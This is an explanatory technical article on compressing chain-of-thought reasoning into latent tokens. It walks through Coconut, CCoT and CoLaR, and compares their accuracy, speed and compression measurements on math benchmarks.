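# Compressing chain-of-thought reasoning into a few latent tokens

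## Written reasoning, latent tokens and how compression is measured

A language model usually does better on a hard question if it first writes out intermediate steps, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. This is slow because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a full run through the network. Since late 2024, several groups have trained models to replace most of this text with a much shorter sequence of continuous vectors, each of which stands in for several words or a whole step. Compressed Chain of Thought (CCoT) trains the vectors to match internal states that the model has when it reads the full chain, while Compressed Latent Reasoning (CoLaR) trains them to match sums of word vectors. Other methods use other targets, but all of them assume that most of the text in a chain is unnecessary for the reasoning and that a few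 vectors can represent the rest.

### How a model produces text

A model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, numbers or punctuation marks. A lookup table converts each token into a vector called its embedding, which has about two thousand numbers in a model with a billion parameters. The embeddings are the input to a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier positions into each position, and the layer then transforms the result. The vector that a layer computes at a position is called a hidden state.

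An output head at the top of the stack converts the last position's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks one token. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) write these probabilities as softmax(Wh), where h is the top-layer hidden state, W is the output head's matrix, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to one. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text, feeds its embedding into the bottom of the stack, and runs the whole stack again.

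Software can store what the layers computed for earlier positions, so a new pass has to process only the new position. But the twentieth pass cannot start until the nineteenth has produced a token. A question of fifty tokens can go through the layers all at once, because every token in it is already available. Generating tokens therefore takes longer than reading the same number of supplied tokens.

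According to *Compressed Chain of Thought* (Cheng and Van Durme, 2024), a chain of m tokens requires m extra passes through the model, plus attention computation that grows with the square of m because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Cheng and Van Durme fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on school mathematics. Answering directly, the model took 0.33 seconds per question on one Nvidia A100 chip and got 8.9% right. Writing the chain first raised accuracy to 31.5% but took 8.10 seconds, about 25 times as long. These chains averaged one and a half times the length of the question, whereas Cheng and Van Durme say that chains from OpenAI's reasoning models run to hundreds of times the question's length.

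Extra tokens help because one pass through the model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only so many operations that depend on one another. Writing a result down as a token lets the next pass start from that result. Cheng and Van Durme estimate, in an idealised case, that if a task needs D successive operations and each of the model's L layers performs one, about D/L generated tokens are enough. A school problem with two or three steps would then need far fewer tokens than any ordinary chain contains. Hao and colleagues similarly argue that most tokens in a chain are there for fluency and a few require real planning, yet the model uses nearly the same computation for each.

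### Seven spoons, with and without words

*Think Silently, Think Fast* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced CoLaR, uses a short arithmetic problem as an example. A set of seven spoons costs $21, and the question is how much five spoons would cost if sold separately. The written chain has two steps, 21/7=3 and 5*3=15, and the answer is 15. A model can reach this answer in several ways.

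| Form of reasoning | What the model generates between question and answer | Reasoning length |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 21/7=3, then 5*3=15, each step in brackets | 13 or 14 tokens |
| No chain | nothing | 0 |
| Latent tokens, two written tokens to each | seven vectors | 7 |
| Latent tokens, five written tokens to each | three vectors | 3 |

The two latent rows come from runs of CoLaR on this problem with compression factors of two and five. The compression factor is the number of written tokens per latent token. CoLaR divides the length of the written chain by this factor and rounds up, so latent lengths of seven and three are both consistent with a written chain of 13 or 14 tokens.

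In the latent rows, the model picks no words until it reaches the answer. Instead, it produces vectors called latent tokens, each of which enters the first layer in place of a word's embedding. Picking a word discards nearly everything in the hidden state except which word was chosen, and a latent token can in principle keep more. The drawback is that a person cannot check a list of two thousand numbers the way they can check 21/7=3 at a glance.

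### Coconut

Most of the later methods extend or react to Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), which Hao and colleagues developed at Meta and published in the same month as CCoT. In ordinary generation, the output head turns the top-layer hidden state into a token, and the token's embedding becomes the next input. Coconut skips these steps and uses the hidden state directly as the next input. A special marker after the question switches this latent mode on, and another switches it off before the answer.

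Training is the hard part because no dataset contains the correct latent tokens. Hao and colleagues first train on full written chains, then replace the written steps with latent tokens in stages. At stage k, they replace the first k steps with k × c latent tokens, where c is a number they choose (two for mathematics). They compute the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) only on the remaining text.

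In the spoons example, the first stage replaces 21/7=3 with two latent tokens, and the model still has to write 5*3=15 and then the answer. To do so, it must either get the 3 from the latent tokens or work it out again from the question. The second stage removes 5*3=15 as well. The schedule for mathematics has three such stages, followed by a last one that deletes whatever remains of longer chains. From then on, the model generates six latent tokens for every problem, whether the original chain had two steps or seven.

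Coconut's training procedure does not require a latent token to resemble the text it replaces. Hao and colleagues state that the objective encourages vectors that help predict the remaining reasoning, rather than vectors that compress the deleted step. CCoT and CoLaR, by contrast, take a target for each latent token from the written chain. Coconut is also slow to train because each latent vector depends on the one before, so an example with n latent tokens needs n + 1 sequential passes.

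GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored 34.1% with Coconut on GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems. It scored 42.9% with written chains and 16.5% with direct answers. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reran the experiment under the original settings in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* and got 34.2% for Coconut and 42.0% for written chains. They had no stake in Coconut doing well, since the rest of their paper argues that the latent tokens do little reasoning. Results for Coconut on larger models conflict.

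Hao and colleagues also ran controls. GPT-2 reached 21.6% when they kept the staged removal but used no latent tokens, and 24.1% when they replaced the fed-back vectors with copies of one fixed, learnable token. With latent tokens but no stages, it reached 14.4%, which is below direct answering. So of the 17.6 points that Coconut gains over direct answering, about five come from the training schedule alone, two and a half from having extra positions to compute in, and ten from feeding the hidden state back.

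The results are quite different on ProsQA, a logic puzzle that the same team built to require planning. Coconut scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written chains, but the fixed tokens reached 96.6% under the same schedule, so the fed-back vectors contributed little to the gain. School mathematics is the harder and more useful test of the mechanism.

### Pause tokens, pruned chains and compressed context

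Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) had already tested a fixed token like the one in that control. In *Think before you speak*, they appended copies of a single learnable "pause" token to the question and ignored the model's output until after the last copy. A model that has read K tokens has K vectors per layer to work with, and M pauses raise that to K + M. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model with pauses scattered through the text, then fine-tuned it with pauses too. Its score on GSM8K rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Scores rose far more on other tasks, especially reading comprehension. When they introduced the pauses only in fine-tuning, the GSM8K score fell.

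Pause tokens add very little time because they are fixed in advance, so the model can process them all in parallel, as it does the tokens of a question. This adds parallel computation but not sequential depth, since no pause token can start from the finished output of the one before it.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that width alone can still achieve a good deal, using rows of dots they call filler tokens. They trained a tiny model to decide whether any three vectors in a list add up to zero, digit by digit, modulo 10. The model solved the task perfectly with dots between the list and its answer, but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps. The dots work because the task splits into independent pieces. Each dot can add one pair of vectors in parallel with the others, and the next layer looks for a third vector that brings the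 sum to zero.

The model had difficulty learning to do this, though. It needed example chains with the same parallel layout, and it did not learn from chains in which later steps used earlier results. The spoons problem requires the second kind of chain, since 5*3 can't be computed until the 3 is known. Cheng and Van Durme's trial of pause tokens on GSM8K is consistent with this. Llama 2 7B reached at most 9.9% accuracy with pause tokens, compared with 8.9% with nothing added.

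Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (a trillion), and found that both gain from dots or from counting without special training. Earlier tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found no benefit. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, but only from 21% to 24% on sums of two remembered facts, such as two atomic numbers. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained nothing on addition.

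Brauer and colleagues then examined the hidden states at the filler dots. Using a second language model to interpret the candidates, they recovered the intermediate values in 82–94% of cases. When they transplanted these states from one problem into another, the first problem's answer moved sharply up the list of candidates for the second, so the model does use the states, and a token that means nothing as text can evidently carry a computed number.

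That finding makes it awkward to define fillers as "empty" and latent tokens as "full". It is safer to distinguish them by how they arise. A filler dot is the same input every time, while a latent token's input is whatever the model computed one pass earlier, and training on written chains shapes what goes into it. Brauer and colleagues' maps of the hidden states fit this distinction. Under filler, intermediate values form in the same layer-by-layer order as in a single ordinary pass, but spread over more positions. In a written derivation, each value appears just before the model writes it.

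Another way to save tokens is to prune the chain but leave it in words. TokenSkip, which Tan and colleagues compare with CoLaR, drops the less informative tokens. The spoons chain could lose its brackets that way, or shrink to "3, 15". *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) mainly presents a self-distillation method, which trains a model on latent tokens to match the internal state the same model has when it sees the written chain. In a side experiment, *CODI* also tested something close to the "3, 15" form by training GPT-2 to write only intermediate results before answering. That model scored 34.0% on GSM8K, level with Coconut. Anyone can read such a chain, so a latent method that can't beat it gives up legibility for very little.

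Compressing text the model already has is a separate problem. Prompt compression methods encode a known document once into a few vectors, which the model uses as it writes. In the spoons example, this would shorten the question. Cheng and Van Durme stress that latent reasoning has to generate vectors for a solution that does not exist yet, each from the one before, so an early error spreads to later vectors.

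### The problems and the training data

Nearly all the measurements use the same few sets of math problems. The last two columns of the table come from Tan and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.2 1B to write full chains. These columns show roughly how long the chains are and how hard each set is for a small model.

| Test set | Contents | Test problems | Mean written chain, tokens | Accuracy with written chain |
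|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school word problems | 1,319 | 25.6 | 49.4% |
| GSM-Hard | GSM8K problems with much larger numbers | about 1,000 | 34.2 | 11.9% |
| SVAMP | simple word problems with small variations in wording | 1,000 | 12.1 | 59.8% |
| MultiArith | simple problems with several arithmetic steps | 600 | 13.7 | 93.2% |
| MATH | algebra, geometry, number theory, calculus and more | 5,000 | 210 | 9.7% |

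MATH has its own training set of 7,500 problems. For the other four, researchers usually train on an enlarged version of GSM8K and use GSM-Hard, SVAMP and MultiArith to test whether the skill carries over.

GSM8k-Aug is that enlarged version. Its makers prompted GPT-4 to write more problems in the style of GSM8K, and *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) reports 385,620 training examples and 500 validation examples. Its reasoning chains are bare equations, like those for the spoons. GSM8k-Aug-NL has the same problems with full sentences around the equations. Cheng and Van Durme instead trained CCoT on the roughly 9,000 chains that come with the original GSM8K, which are written in sentences.

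Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on both versions of the reasoning chains, one written in sentences and the other in bare equations. With sentences, the chains averaged 62.1 tokens and the model scored 34.8% on GSM8K. With equations, they averaged 25.1 tokens and it scored 44.1%. Removing the prose therefore shortened the chains by a factor of about 2.5 and raised accuracy, while keeping every step readable. Coconut, CODI and CoLaR usually start from the equation-only chains, so their compression factors measure only the further reduction. The same number of latent tokens gives a much higher factor when measured against the sentences. CODI uses six latent tokens in both cases, and its compression factor is 3.1 for equations and 7.8 for sentences.

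The compression ratio of 3.1 depends on which tokens are counted. Shen and colleagues divide the 25.1 tokens of written reasoning by eight, which covers six latent tokens and the two markers that open and close latent mode. Dividing by the six latent tokens alone would give 4.2. Hao and colleagues list 8.2 tokens for Coconut, which uses six latent tokens, and 2.2 for a model that writes no reasoning, so their count evidently includes the answer.

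### Recovered share

Accuracy under compression needs two reference points. The direct-answer baseline is the same model trained to answer with no intermediate tokens. The written-chain baseline is the same model trained to write the full chain before answering. The gap between them is what written reasoning is worth to that model on that test, and the recovered share is the part of the gap that a latent method closes:

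recovered share = (latent − direct) / (written − direct)

Suppose a model gets 30% of problems right when it answers directly, 60% with a written chain and 45% with latent tokens. The written chain adds 30 percentage points over answering directly and the latent tokens add 15, so the recovered share is 50%.

Papers more often divide the latent score by the written one, which gives 75% for these invented numbers. That ratio makes every method look better, because a model that answers without reasoning would already get 50%. For example, Shen and colleagues report that CODI on Llama 3.2 1B keeps 90.3% of the written-chain performance, scoring 55.6% against 61.6%. But the direct-answer baseline scored 30.9%, half the written score, so the recovered share is 80%. On GPT-2 the two measures nearly agree, at 99% and 98%, because CODI scores almost as high as the written chain there.

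For Coconut on GPT-2, the recovered share is 17.6 out of 26.4 points, or two thirds. Hao and colleagues report an uncertainty of 1.5 points either way for the latent score, which puts the share between 61% and 72%. One point of accuracy on GSM8K's test set is only about 13 problems, so when the two baselines are close together, a few problems can change the share a lot.

The latent, direct-answer and written-chain scores should all come from the same experiment. Shen and colleagues report 61.6% on GSM8K for Llama 3.2 1B with written chains, while Tan and colleagues report 49.4% after training on the same data. Using Shen and colleagues' GPT-2 baselines, 19.1% for direct answers and 44.1% for written chains, would cut the recovered share for Coconut's 34.1% from 67% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues' rerun on GSM8K confirms Coconut's accuracy but can't confirm its recovered share, because it has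 no direct-answer score.

A high share does not prove that the latent tokens caused the improvement, either. GPT-2 recovered 19% of the gap under Coconut's schedule with no latent tokens. Training of this kind can make a model better at reaching the answer from the question without using the latent tokens, and the formula counts that gain in full.

### Percentages and seconds

Papers in this field use % for both percentage-point gains and relative gains, so a rise in accuracy from 30% to 45% may be reported as either 15% or 50%. CODI's abstract claims a 28.2% improvement over Coconut. This is a relative gain, from 34.1% to 43.7%, or 9.6 points. The abstract of CoLaR, by Tan and colleagues, claims 14.1% higher accuracy than earlier latent methods. This gain is in points, from 27.6% to 41.7% on average over four test sets. The abstracts alone make CODI's gain look twice as large as CoLaR's,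 but it is smaller in points. The models and test sets also differ, so the two gains are not closely comparable.

Papers sometimes mix relative changes and percentage points in the same sentence. Tan and colleagues write that CoLaR shortens the chain by 53.3% with a loss of only 4.8%. The 53.3% is a relative reduction in length, from 21.4 tokens to 10.0. The 4.8% is a drop in accuracy measured in percentage points, from 53.6% to 48.8%, which is a relative loss of about 9%.

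Compressing the chain reduces inference time by a smaller factor than it reduces token count, because the model still has to read the question and produce the answer. On GSM8k-Aug, Shen and colleagues' GPT-2 took 0.17 seconds per problem with a written chain and 0.062 with CODI, a speedup of 2.7 for a compression factor of 3.1. When the written chain used full sentences, the compression factor was 7.8 and the speedup 5.9. The model that answered directly, without a chain, took 0.035 seconds, so more than half of CODI's time went to reading the question and producing the answer, and compressing further could save little.

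Some kinds of token also take more time than others. Cheng and Van Durme timed pause tokens and CCoT's latent tokens at the same reasoning length, a tenth of the written chain. The pause tokens added 0.04 seconds to the direct answer and the latent tokens added 0.45, because the model has to generate latent tokens one after another. Using more latent tokens therefore takes more time, and it may not improve accuracy. When *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) raised the number of latent tokens in Coconut from 6 to 21, accuracy on GSM8K stayed between 31% and 34% while the speedup fell from 3.14 to 1.38.

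## Compressed Chain of Thought and the prediction of hidden states

CCoT grew out of the observation that a model can answer a question using only a small part of what it computes while reading a written chain. A model that has read a question and a full chain has a hidden state for every token of the chain in every layer, and it attends to all of them as it answers. Cheng and Van Durme kept a small subset of these states and trained the model to answer from the question and that subset alone. They report that accuracy did not fall.

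That alone saves little time, because the model still has to write the whole chain before a program can select anything from it. CCoT therefore trains the model to produce the selected states directly from the question. It uses two adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The generating adapter produces the latent tokens, and the answering adapter turns them into an answer. A small classifier ends the latent sequence.

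### Choosing the states to imitate

During training, the unmodified model processes a question, its written chain and its answer. A scorer then selects a fraction r of the chain's m tokens, rounded up to k = ⌈r × m⌉ positions. A chain of 100 tokens gives ten latent tokens at r = 0.1 and five at r = 0.05, which are compression factors of 10 and 20. The method becomes the two baselines at the extremes of r, with ordinary training on the written chain at r = 1 and training on answers alone at r = 0.

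The scorer is a single linear layer applied to the hidden state at one fixed layer. Cheng and Van Durme took it from Qin and colleagues' work on compressing context, rather than training a new one to find the important steps of a calculation. It mostly selects punctuation marks and articles.

This is less strange than it sounds, because the target is the hidden state at that position, not the token itself. At the bracket that closes 5*3=15 in the spoons problem, the model can attend to everything before it, so the hidden state there may well hold the 15. This is plausible because Brauer and colleagues found computed numbers in the hidden states at filler dots, which are meaningless tokens.

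Each target consists of one hidden state per layer. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so each latent token has 32 vectors to match.

### Training the generating adapter

The adapter learns one layer at a time. To train layer i, the software runs the input through the first i layers, compares the result with the true states at that layer, and updates only that layer's adapter weights. It then freezes them and moves up. Cheng and Van Durme found that this improved the latent tokens. The loss at each layer is

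loss = (1/k) × Σ MSE(zᵢ, ẑᵢ) / σ²(zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the true state for latent token i, ẑᵢ is the adapter's prediction, MSE is the mean squared difference between their entries, and σ² is the variance of the true state. The sum runs over the k latent tokens.

Hidden states have far larger values in some layers than in others, so without the division by the variance, the same learning rate would not suit every layer. The division also gives the loss a natural scale, where a perfect copy scores 0 and a prediction that sets every entry to the vector's average scores 1.

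This loss treats all the entries of a vector alike, so an adapter can reduce it a good deal by correctly predicting what most states at a comma have in common, while missing the part that holds the result of the calculation. This stage of training doesn't check whether the predicted state leads to the right answer.

### Feeding back the middle layer

The generating adapter also needs an input at each latent position, and Cheng and Van Durme considered several candidates.

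Using the embeddings of the selected tokens as inputs would make the targets easiest to match, since those inputs produced the targets. But at test time there is no chain to take them from, so the model would have to predict a sequence of commas and articles removed from their surrounding text, which is close to random. Repeating a single learned vector at every position would avoid this problem, but then, as with pause tokens, no latent token would start from the result of the one before it.

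To produce each latent token, Compressed Chain of Thought takes the previous latent token's hidden state from a fixed middle layer and feeds it into the bottom of the model. For the first latent token, it uses the hidden state at the question's last token.

Accuracy depends heavily on which layer's state is fed back. At r = 0.05, feeding back the state from layer 15 gave 15.1% on GSM8K, compared with 8.7% for layer 3 and 9.2% for layer 31. The same model scores 8.9% when it answers directly, so the latent tokens made almost no difference when the state came from layer 3 or 31.

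A plausible explanation is that layer 3 has not computed enough to be useful, while layer 31 is already specialised for predicting the next word, and the word after a comma reveals little about the calculation. Coconut does benefit from feeding back the top-layer state, but its training adjusts that state to help predict the remaining text. CCoT's training instead makes the state match the one the unmodified model had at a comma or an article, whether or not that state is useful.

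### Answering and stopping

The original model wasn't trained on compressed chains of this kind and can't be expected to use them well, so Cheng and Van Durme train a separate answering adapter. The generating adapter first produces the latent tokens one after another, then the answering adapter learns to predict the answer's tokens from the question and those latent tokens.

While the generating adapter is learning, each position receives the true previous state, a practice called teacher forcing. In the answering stage, each position instead receives the state the generating adapter has just produced, including any errors, as it will at test time. The answering adapter can therefore learn to tolerate some of those errors.

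Accuracy fell when Cheng and Van Durme also used the answer loss to update the whole generating adapter, even though this loss, unlike the squared error, reflects how useful the latent tokens are for answering. One likely reason is that the adapter's lower layers determine the state that becomes the next input, so changing them alters every later latent token.

At test time there is no written chain, so the number of latent tokens cannot be calculated from m. Instead, a binary classifier takes the top-layer state of each new latent token and outputs "continue" or "stop". After a "stop", the program inserts a marker and the answering adapter generates the answer as ordinary text.

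### Accuracy and speed on GSM8K

Cheng and Van Durme tested the method on the chat version of Llama 2 7B.

| Form of reasoning | Compression factor | Accuracy | Seconds per question | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | no chain | 8.9% | 0.33 | 0% |
| CCoT, r = 0.05 | 20 | 15.1% | 0.49 | 27% |
| CCoT, r = 0.1 | 10 | 17.9% | 0.78 | 40% |
| Written chain | 1 | 31.5% | 8.10 | 100% |

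Each accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point. The gain over direct answering is far too large to be due to chance, but the 2.8-point difference between the two CCoT settings is less certain. Pause tokens at the same two lengths scored 9.2% and 9.9%, recovering 1% and 4% of the gap, and these gains are within sampling error.

CCoT was about 10 times faster than writing out the chain at a compression factor of 10, and about 17 times faster at a factor of 20, but it lost most of the benefit of writing the chain.

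The returns also shrink quickly. The first 5% of the chain's length raised accuracy by 6.2 points over the direct answer, and the next 5% raised it by another 2.8, while the added time grew from 0.16 to 0.45 seconds. Cheng and Van Durme report that accuracy levels off above an r of about 0.2.

The CCoT paper also argues that its method needs less data than Coconut, because it adapted a larger model with about 9,000 training problems, while Coconut used roughly 400,000. But Coconut recovered two thirds of the gap on GPT-2 and CCoT recovered two fifths on Llama 2, so the two results don't show which method would need less data for the same gain.

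The abstract also overstates the method's flexibility. It describes the number of latent tokens as adjustable on demand, to trade speed against accuracy, but r is fixed before training. It determines how many states the scorer selects, how much of the chain lies between one target and the next, and when the classifier learns to stop. Moving from a factor of 20 to a factor of 10 therefore requires retraining. An operator could get some of this flexibility by keeping several trained versions and choosing between them for each question. Within one trained version, the number of latent tokens still varies between questions, since longer chains have more targets.

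### Storing the states and predicting them

If using the true hidden states loses no accuracy but using predicted ones lowers it to 17.9%, the loss must come from the prediction. A few vectors can hold what the model needs to answer, but it is hard to produce the right vectors without first writing the chain.

The plateau in accuracy supports this reading, because it occurs when the latent sequence is only a fifth as long as the written chain. If the latent tokens were simply too few to hold the reasoning, adding more should keep raising accuracy until it approached that of the written chain.

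However, the lossless result doesn't establish that a few vectors can replace the steps of reasoning. The true states come from a model that has already processed the whole chain, including its last line. If one of the selected positions falls after the final result, its hidden state may simply contain the answer, and an adapter that extracts only that answer will be as accurate as one that uses the full chain.

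On this view, predicting the hidden states is difficult because it amounts to solving the problem. At a compression factor of 20, one latent token has to reach the state that the written chain reached after 20 tokens, each with its own pass through the network. When a selected state holds an intermediate result, the generating adapter has to compute that result before it can match the state.

Part of each target also cannot be predicted from the question, even in principle, because the state at a comma depends on how the writer phrased that chain and which comma the scorer selected. When several targets are possible, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average, but the model may not be able to continue either of two different solutions from the average of their states.

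The generating adapter learns with true hidden states as inputs but then has to run on its own outputs, so errors accumulate as each imperfect state becomes the input for the next. In a written chain, choosing a token removes small errors. When the model picks the token "3", the next pass receives the exact embedding of "3", however uncertain the hidden state behind it was. A wrong choice still does damage. In a latent sequence, small errors stay in the vector, so a longer sequence allows more computation but also more drift, which would explain a plateau.

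### Width and depth

Cheng and Van Durme also give a theoretical reason to expect latent tokens to help more than pause tokens. Both add width, meaning more vectors for each layer to process, but only latent tokens add depth, because the model generates them in sequence.

The theorem behind this gives the estimate that D successive operations need about D/L generated tokens in a model with L layers. It describes an idealised model in which each layer carries out one complete operation of the task, a single vector holds each intermediate result, and the next pass receives that result intact. Under those conditions, some setting of the weights can solve the task. The theorem doesn't show that training will find that setting, and the GSM8K results suggest that training often fails to.

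Feeding back layer 15 also reduces the depth that CCoT gains, because the state that re-enters at the bottom has passed through only about half of the 32 layers. Later latent tokens can attend to what the upper layers computed, but only from layers above those. Each latent token therefore adds about 15 layers to the longest possible sequence of dependent operations, while a written token adds 32. Feeding back layer 31 would restore nearly all of that depth, but in the ablation it removed nearly all of the improvement.

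The model can't have lacked depth. Ten latent tokens at 15 layers each add 150 successive layers, which should be more than enough for a school problem with a handful of steps, even if each step takes several layers.

The comparison with pause tokens doesn't isolate the effect of depth either. CCoT scored eight points higher at the same reasoning length, but unlike pause tokens, its tokens are both generated in sequence and learned from the hidden states of a written chain. The pause tokens were also at a disadvantage because Llama 2 hadn't been pretrained with them, and Goyal and colleagues had seen a gain on GSM8K only with such pretraining.

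Broader evidence suggests that written reasoning helps most where steps depend on one another. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compared three models with and without written chains, using 800 questions from each of four test sets. Averaged over the models, the chains added 60.6 points on GSM8K and 60.5 on MATH, but only 3.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and 1.4 on ARC, a set of school science questions.

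The depth argument predicts this contrast, but part of it has a simpler explanation. One of the models, Qwen-7B, already scored 90.5% on ARC's science questions without a chain, compared with 23.1% on GSM8K, so it had much less room to improve on ARC. Serial depth alone also does not explain why the effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, ranged from a loss of 28.7 points to a gain of 23.2 depending on the model.

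### Later tests of CCoT

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) came closest to replicating CCoT in *SynAdapt*, where they built a version called CompressCoT as a baseline for their own method. They changed the scorer to LLMLingua-2, which rates the importance of each token in a text. They also used a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and harder training problems, with written chains of up to 12,000 tokens.

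Their version averaged 46.5% across five mathematics benchmarks. The same model trained only on answers averaged 47.0%, and the original model, which writes long chains, averaged 73.3%, so by this measure the latent tokens recovered none of the gap between these two.

CompressCoT's small deficit against answer-only training is not meaningful. Two of the five benchmarks are sets of 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and CompressCoT solved one fewer problem in each. On GSM8K it was slightly ahead, at 88.2% against 87.1%. The other latent methods did not do much better in this setting either, with Coconut averaging 47.6% and CODI 45.9%.

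The answer-only baseline generated about 210 tokens per GSM8K question, far more than it takes to state a number, so its "answers" evidently contained written working. Latent tokens therefore had less to add than they would in a model that has to give the result immediately. The test is evidence against adding CCoT to a model that still writes out short solutions, but it doesn't show whether Cheng and Van Durme's original figures would hold up on Llama 2 with the original scorer.

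Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained to match a few isolated tokens from a chain learns poorly because those tokens do not form coherent reasoning. This is only partly true of CCoT as originally designed, since the hidden state at a selected position reflects all the text before it. But there are still jumps between successive targets, and the adapter has to make each one in a single pass.

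They instead construct targets that are useful by design. For each training question, they start with 512 random vectors and adjust them, keeping the model's weights fixed, until the model gives the correct answer. They also push the model's hidden state just after the vectors towards the one that the written chain of thought produces. The model then learns to generate these vectors from the question, refining a draft of all of them several times instead of producing them one at a time.

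This raised the average to 50.3%. Leaving out only the constructed targets gave 48.0%, so the better targets added about two points. The full method was still 23 points below the written chain. As in CCoT, vectors that lead the model to the right answer exist for each training question, but it is hard to generate equally good ones for a new question.

*SemCoT* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes CCoT as matching only keywords from the written reasoning. That description is hard to reconcile with Cheng and Van Durme's remark that the scorer mostly selects punctuation and articles. *SemCoT* has no new results for CCoT, but it tests its own and other latent methods on the same Llama 2 chat model. With one latent token at test time, these methods scored between 3.0% and 9.8% on GSM8K, with *SemCoT*'s own scoring highest. CCoT scored much higher, at 15.1%, but it used more latent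 tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. The results do suggest that it is difficult to make latent reasoning work on Llama 2.

Accuracy also fell when He and colleagues raised the number of latent tokens from one to five. They take this as a sign that a single vector already holds the reasoning concisely, but the drop would be equally expected if the extra vectors added mostly noise. Shen and colleagues found a similar limit in CODI and Coconut, which both peaked in accuracy at six latent tokens. Neither method trains its latent tokens to match selected states from the chain, so CCoT's choice of targets can't fully explain its plateau.

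*Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) compared direct supervision, which gives each latent token its own target as CCoT does, with indirect supervision, which matches only the state at the end. The paper's own direct method, which uses averaged word embeddings as targets instead of hidden states, was competitive with indirect methods on simplified chains of under 100 tokens. On tasks with chains of several hundred tokens, performance dropped by roughly 65% under both kinds of supervision.

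## CoLaR and the summing of word embeddings

CoLaR's targets are much simpler than CCoT's. Tan and colleagues look up the embeddings of a few consecutive tokens, add them together, and train the model to generate the sum. An embedding depends only on the token, so "3" contributes the same vector wherever it appears in a chain. CCoT has to run the model over the whole written chain to get its targets, and each target depends on all the text before it.

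Summing embeddings also limits what a latent token can contain. The hidden state at a comma may hold a result the model worked out while reading, but a sum of embeddings holds only the words that went into it. If a group includes the 3 from 21/7=3, the model has to do the division in its layers before it can generate that group's sum. CoLaR's latent sequence is therefore close to a written chain with several words at each position.

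### The scaled sum

For a compression factor c, CoLaR cuts the chain into groups of c tokens and turns each group's embeddings into one vector:

latent token = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_c) / √c

The spoons chain has 14 tokens, counting each step's opening and closing brackets as one token each. A compression factor of two gives seven pairs. A factor of five gives the groups "<< 21 / 7 =", "3 >> << 5 *" and "3 = 15 >>". The grouping depends only on token count, not on where a step begins or ends. To generate the summed embedding of the second group, the model has to work out 21/7 and choose the next operation in one pass.

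The obvious way to merge vectors is to average them, which means dividing by c rather than √c. Tan and colleagues avoid this because it shrinks the vectors. Suppose each entry of an embedding is a random number with mean zero and variance σ², and the embeddings of different tokens are uncorrelated. The variances of uncorrelated numbers add up, so an entry of the plain sum has variance cσ². Dividing by a number divides the variance by that number's square:

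variance of the average = cσ² / c² = σ² / c

variance of the scaled sum = cσ² / c = σ²

In Llama 3.2 1B, the entries of an embedding have a standard deviation of about 0.02. Averaging five embeddings would reduce this to about 0.009, while the scaled sum leaves it at 0.02. The argument depends on the mean being near zero, since the scaled sum would multiply any nonzero mean by √c. Tan and colleagues report that the mean is near zero in most pretrained models.

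In two dimensions, the same effect appears as a change in length. Let the embedding of "/" be (3, 4) and that of "7" be (4, −3). Both have length 5, and they are perpendicular, the geometric counterpart of being uncorrelated. Their sum is (7, 1). The average, (3.5, 0.5), has a length of about 3.5, while the scaled sum, (4.95, 0.71), has a length of 5.

The scaling preserves the typical length, but not the length of every group. Two copies of "/" would give (4.24, 5.66), which has length 7.1, because a vector is perfectly correlated with itself.

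Under the same assumptions, a sum still identifies the words in it fairly well. The cosine similarity between the sum and each of its words is 1/√c, which is 0.71 for a pair and 0.45 for a group of five. In 2,048 dimensions, an unrelated word's similarity to the sum would typically be within a few hundredths of zero. Real embeddings fit these assumptions less well, since similar numbers have similar embeddings, but the space is easily large enough for a sum of two to five words to preserve their identities.

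### Word order

CoLaR's formula discards the order of the words within a group, because a sum is the same in any order. If the toy vectors also include "−" = (0, 5) and "5" = (5, 0), the three-token group "7−5" gives (4, −3) + (0, 5) + (5, 0) = (9, 2), which becomes (5.20, 1.15) after dividing by √3. The group "5−7" has the same three vectors and therefore the same target, although 7−5 equals 2 and 5−7 equals −2.

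Larger groups can also make operands and results indistinguishable. If a group of five tokens covered a whole equation, 7−5=2 and 7−2=5 would have the same target.

This happens in the spoons problem even at a factor of two. The third pair is "=" and "3", from the end of 21/7=3, and the sixth is "3" and "=", from the middle of 5*3=15. The two pairs have identical targets, though the 3 is a result in the first and an operand in the second.

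These results follow from the formula and don't show that CoLaR confuses the two cases in practice. CoLaR keeps the order of the groups, so the model can tell a third latent token from a sixth. Later positions can also attend to the hidden states for each latent token, which may hold more information than the sum. But the vector fed back into the model as input doesn't preserve the order of tokens within each group, and more information is lost as c grows because a longer group has more possible orders.

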